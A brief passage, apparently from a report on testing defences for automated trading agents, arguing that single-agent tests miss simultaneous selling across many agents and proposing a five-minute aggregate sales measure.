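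Tests on single agents also can't show whether a defence stops many agents from selling at once. With a cap on trade size, every agent might still make a small mistaken sale in the same minute, while random waiting times might spread those sales over an hour. Measuring the largest total amount that all agents sell within any five minutes would show this difference.
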